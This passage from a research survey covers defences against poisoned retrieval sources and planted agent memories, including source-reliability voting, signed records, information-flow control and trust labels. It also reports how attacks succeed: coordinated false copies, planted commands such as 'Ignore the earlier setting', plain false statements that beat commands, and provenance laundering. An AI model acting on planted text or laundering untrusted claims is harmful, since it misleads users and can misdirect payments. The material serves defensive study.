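| One unknown website and one of the textbooks | 3 to 1 for multiplication |

The second row assumes that the system can't tell that the five websites have the same owner. The system could defend itself by trusting unknown websites less. If it assumes they are right only 60% of the time, the odds still favor the two textbooks over the five websites by about 11 to 1, and the attacker would need eleven websites to outweigh them. But this doesn't help if the attacker has altered a textbook, and it also discounts honest websites that the system doesn't know. If ten independent websites had all noticed the same mistake in both textbooks, the odds would still favor the textbooks by about 1.4 to 1.

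### Estimating reliability from agreement

Someone has to set the weights. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them without human fact-checkers. Their system, RA-RAG, starts with a set of test questions:

1. It gives every source the same weight.
2. For each question, it has the model answer from one source's documents at a time, then takes a weighted vote over the answers.
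3. It scores each source by how often its answers matched the winning one, leaving out questions on which the source had nothing relevant.
4. It turns each score $\hat{w}_i$ into a new weight $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of sources, and repeats from step 2 until the weights settle.

With nine sources, a source that matches the winning answer 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and a source that matches it 10% of the time gets −0.1. For each question, the system consults the most reliable sources first and stops once four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9 and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

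The researchers tested RA-RAG on nine simulated sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B.

| Adversaries among nine sources | Ordinary RAG | One vote per source | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

The agreement-based method could work with seven adversaries out of nine sources because each simulated adversary chose its falsehood at random from nine. If all nine sources cover a question, the right answer gets 2.5 votes on average and each false one gets only about 0.7, so the truth usually wins in step 2. If the seven adversaries agreed on one falsehood, it would get about six votes, and the system would then rate the adversaries as reliable and the honest sources as unreliable. Hwang and colleagues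 didn't test coordinated adversaries.

*CrEst* (2025) also estimates credibility from agreement, by measuring how similar the documents are in meaning. Near-copies of the same false claim would presumably get high credibility scores here too.

RA-RAG's estimates for three real sources were close to fact-checkers' verdicts. For one politician, it estimated that 17.5% of 388 claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to PolitiFact. For an account on X that posts breaking news, it estimated 66%, compared with 74%. The system checked these claims against Google News, which may have returned fact-checks of the same claims, so these sources were probably easier to judge than sources on obscure subjects. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable account can start spreading falsehoods after someone hacks it. Its estimate would stay high until the next update.

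### Using search rank

Web search engines already try to rank trustworthy pages above spam. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use this ranking to choose which documents the model reads:

1. As in RobustRAG, the model answers from each document separately. The system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
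3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model reads that set together and writes the final answer.

If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the chosen set contains all the honest documents and no others. In simulations with an imperfect checker, malicious documents rarely entered the chosen set until about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

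In this version, rank only breaks ties. Five copies of a falsehood agree with each other, so they would beat two trusted documents. A second version, for longer lists, uses rank more directly by drawing 20 random pairs from 50 documents, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. It then applies the same procedure to the pairs. The top document has about a 99% chance of being in at least one pair, and the last has about a 2% chance.

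The table shows accuracy on 100 news questions when one of ten documents contained a false passage, repeated ten times. It uses the first version.

| Model | Method | No attack | Top document false | Tenth document false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
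| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG both with and without the attack, probably because the model generates its final answer from whole documents instead of a few keywords. It took 0.61 seconds per question with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG. Like RobustRAG, it may fail on questions that need two passages.

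Relying on rank also makes the top position more useful to an attacker. When the researchers planted a command instead of a falsehood, the second version gave the attacker's answer about 22% of the time if the command was in the top document and 1% if it was in the last. RobustRAG did better against a command in the top document.

Rank isn't always a sign of trustworthiness, either. In a private document store, it often reflects only similarity to the query, which is easy to fake. Shen and colleagues also used a reranker to reorder the Google results by relevance. Their tests therefore show that the method resists low-ranked attacks, but not that it is hard for attackers to rank highly.

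### Telling the model how credible each document is

A system can also label each document's credibility and leave the weighing to the model. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) labels documents high, medium or low. A document's label starts from its relevance, drops if the document is old, and can't be higher than the reliability of its source. Refund approvals would therefore lose credibility as they age, even though they came from the shop itself.

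Models of that period made limited use of such labels, so the researchers trained smaller models to use them more. They labelled the documents for existing questions, had GPT-3.5 write explanations that mentioned the labels and led to the known answer, and fine-tuned the smaller models on these explanations.

One test used multiple-choice news questions with three fake articles for every real one. Mistral-7B answered 20% correctly without labels, 32% with labels, and 61% with labels after training. Llama-2-7B scored 18%, 21%, and 44% under the same conditions. But a Llama-2-7B trained on the same questions without labels scored around 40%, so most of that model's improvement came from training to answer questions.

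In this test, every fake article had a label marking its source as unreliable, but an attacker would try to avoid that label. The trained Llama model also depended on accurate labels. On a set of questions that require combining several documents, it got 34% right when a retriever assigned the labels and 63% when the labels were perfect.

A system can also discard documents with low credibility. For ChatGPT, this worked better than labelling on questions where some documents were outdated (77% against 67%). It worked worse on one set of multi-document questions (32% against 40%), apparently because it removed documents needed for the answer.

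### Signed records in an agent's memory

Srivastava and He propose two remedies for MemoryGraft, their attack that plants records of supposedly successful tasks. They tested neither. In the first, the agent signs each record with a secret key after the environment has confirmed that the task succeeded:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(q \,\|\, R_q),\, K_{\text{priv}}\big)$$

Here $H$ turns the request $q$ and the steps $R_q$ into a short fingerprint, and $K_{\text{priv}}$ is the key. The agent ignores any retrieved record without a valid signature. An attacker who writes records through a document's code doesn't have the key, so the agent would discard those records.

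The second remedy would lower a record's retrieval score according to how likely the record is to break the agent's safety rules, and suppress records whose likelihood is above a threshold. It could catch a record of skipping validation, even one with a valid signature. But it depends on a model classifying the shortcut as unsafe, which is harder when the rule it breaks is a shop's own refund policy.

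*SMSR* (2026) develops the signature idea and proves it secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. A trusted server uses a secret key to compute a tag for each record from its content, session and time. To limit the damage from bad records that still get in, the system also runs the model several times on random samples of the valid records and returns the majority verdict.

A signature proves that a record came through the approved route and hasn't been changed since, but not that the record is right. A bad record that the agent wrote itself, as in MINJA and MemPoison, could get a valid signature, and so could later records that imitate it. The seven old refund approvals would also have valid signatures, so the agent couldn't tell from signatures alone that it should follow last Tuesday's refusal.

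*MemLineage* therefore records which retrieved entries influenced each new entry, as well as the signatures. An entry that depends strongly on untrusted text counts as untrusted, and so do entries that depend strongly on it. This was the only one of three configurations that stopped all the attacks in the paper's tests. But the tests used a deterministic set-up designed to isolate the mechanism, so they provide little evidence of how reliably a model can judge which entries influenced its work.

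### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Information-flow control limits what can happen when false text misleads a model. Every piece of data is labeled trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might forbid sending money to an account number that came from an email.

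Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this design, the dual LLM pattern, in which a planner model works from the user's request and a second model reads the untrusted documents. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted subset of Python and checks the origin of the data in each tool call, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports that FIDES securely completed a wide range of tasks on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with a modest loss of usefulness.

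Suppose the shop's agent plans to look up the order, check the date and then issue a refund. If the planner never reads stored records, a planted one can't remove the date check, but the planner also can't learn from genuine ones. An agent that learns from past tasks has to let its planner read some records, so the protection depends on choosing the right ones.

These designs also don't prevent the agent from being wrong. If a false document gives the refund period as thirty days, the agent may tell a customer that a late return is fine. That answer does harm even though the agent makes no forbidden tool call. Karunanidhi (2026) makes this point in *Utility Under Attack* about systems like CaMeL, which don't address false beliefs because the attack leaves the agent's sequence of actions unchanged.

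### Do models respect labels without enforcement?

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether showing labels to a model is enough. Six models worked as office assistants for 60 simulated sessions, paying invoices and sending reports for invented companies. Outside documents contained false payment details or contacts, and instructions to copy material to an outside address. With labels shown, the model saw each memory's source and trust level. With labels enforced, a program also kept trusted and untrusted memories separate, and the user had to confirm any action that used an untrusted value.

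The first three columns of figures show the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. The last three show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without asking the user, in runs with no planted items.

| Model | Attack: no defence | Attack: labels shown | Attack: enforced | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: labels shown | Tasks: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
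| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted memory in its context and used one of them, it used the trusted one in all 990 cases. The failures occurred when only untrusted memories were available. Llama used them in 347 of 349 requests that required an action, and GPT-6.1 Terra used them in 145 of 214.

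The remaining 5% for Llama came from confirmation requests that the simulated user wrongly approved. This user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, Llama's figure rose to 15%. Real users who see many such requests may well stop reading them.

These success rates and the confirmation rule cover only actions. Some requests asked for a draft instead, such as adding a supplier to a payment sheet without paying anything. When labels were shown and only untrusted memories were available, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used those memories to act, but it used them in 74 of 156 drafts. A false account number could get into a draft this way, and a person might later send money to that account.

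The attacks used simple, fixed text that didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The attacks also planted only values and instructions, so the results don't show whether a model would discount an untrusted worked example in the same way.

### Training models to rank their inputs

Developers train models to give text from tools less authority, which may explain why most of these models respected labels. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called this approach the instruction hierarchy in a 2024 paper. The developer's instructions rank first, then the user's, then text from tools and other outside sources. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Motwani considers this explanation plausible but didn't test it.

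The hierarchy is about whose commands to obey. It offers less guidance on false information, because a user who asks an agent to search the web wants it to use what it finds. Motwani's results without any defence show the difference. Planted instructions to copy material never succeeded in four of the six models, but planted values for details the user hadn't given succeeded 44% to 100% of the time in five of the six.

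The wording had a similar effect on what the models stored. The five models other than Llama saved something from 12% of the planted documents that used blunt commands such as "Ignore the earlier setting", and from 53% of those that only stated the new value. So an attacker can do better against current models by making a plain false statement instead of giving a command.

An older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed the opposite pattern in one of Shen and colleagues' tests, which used ordinary RAG to write biographies. The biographies scored 81 out of 100 with no attack, 10 when the last of ten documents contained a planted command, and 73 when it contained a false passage. The tasks are too different to measure progress, but models seem to have become better at resisting planted commands than planted falsehoods.

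A model could obey the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still imitate a wrong example in a tool result. Most tests would miss this because, like those of Laddha and colleagues and *MemoryDojo*, they use commands. A test for demonstrations would put a wrong worked example in a tool result and one that contradicts it in the developer's prompt, with no command in either.

### When distrust removes the answer

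Karunanidhi's experiment comes closer to planted demonstrations. Each planted memory was a short exchange in which a user asks a question and an assistant gives a false answer, for example that the user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These exchanges have the form of demonstrations but convey factual claims. They made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test rejected none of the 360 false memories.

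The system, which Karunanidhi helped to build, also ranked memories by a sum of their similarity to the query and their trust level. At the default setting, this made no detectable difference. The trust term could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, and the false memories gained 0.32 in similarity just by being phrased like the questions.

A stronger setting raised accuracy again, but mostly by excluding everything untrusted. It subtracted 0.245 from an untrusted memory's score, while a perfect match to the query added only 0.45. Other things being equal, a perfect untrusted match would rank below a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.46. When trusted memories contained the answers and most of the untrusted ones were harmless, this setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. When the answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded every memory containing them for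 all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted memories an agent retrieves, instead of lowering their scores. An agent that retrieves five records might allow at most two untrusted ones. An attacker then couldn't fill the list, but a useful email could still be included. Nobody has built this yet, and it wouldn't show which of the two untrusted records is reliable.

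In Motwani's test, enforcement was less burdensome because the user could vouch for outside facts that the agent didn't trust. The user confirmed each legitimate fact in one exchange, and the agent then remembered it as the user's own statement. This works for a supplier's account number that the user can check, but it would work less well for a research assistant that relies on thousands of web pages.

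### Losing track of origins

All these methods need the label to stay attached when an agent summarises or merges its memories. If the agent reads an email and writes "the user prefers refunds by gift card", the summary looks as if it came from the user. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) names this problem, and its method uses the platform's own records to decide what a memory may authorise, regardless of the summary's wording. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that attackers can also launder a claim by having a trusted tool repeat it or by manufacturing agreement between sources. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that untrusted text can also continue to influence an agent after rewording has removed every phrase of the original.

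The cautious solution is to give a merged memory the lowest trust level of its parts. Motwani's system did this when it showed labels without enforcing them. When it merged a user's statement with an untrusted one, it labeled the result untrusted and later let it expire, so the agent asked for the same detail again. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted memories, which is why showing labels hurt some models more than enforcing them did.

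*MemLineage* tries to avoid this by passing on distrust only where the influence was strong. An attacker could try to stay below that threshold by influencing the agent through many weak links. Still, a good record of influence makes it possible to clean up after an attack. In Motwani's enforced version, withdrawing a malicious source also removes everything it influenced, including the agent's own notes, provided that those notes kept the link to the source.
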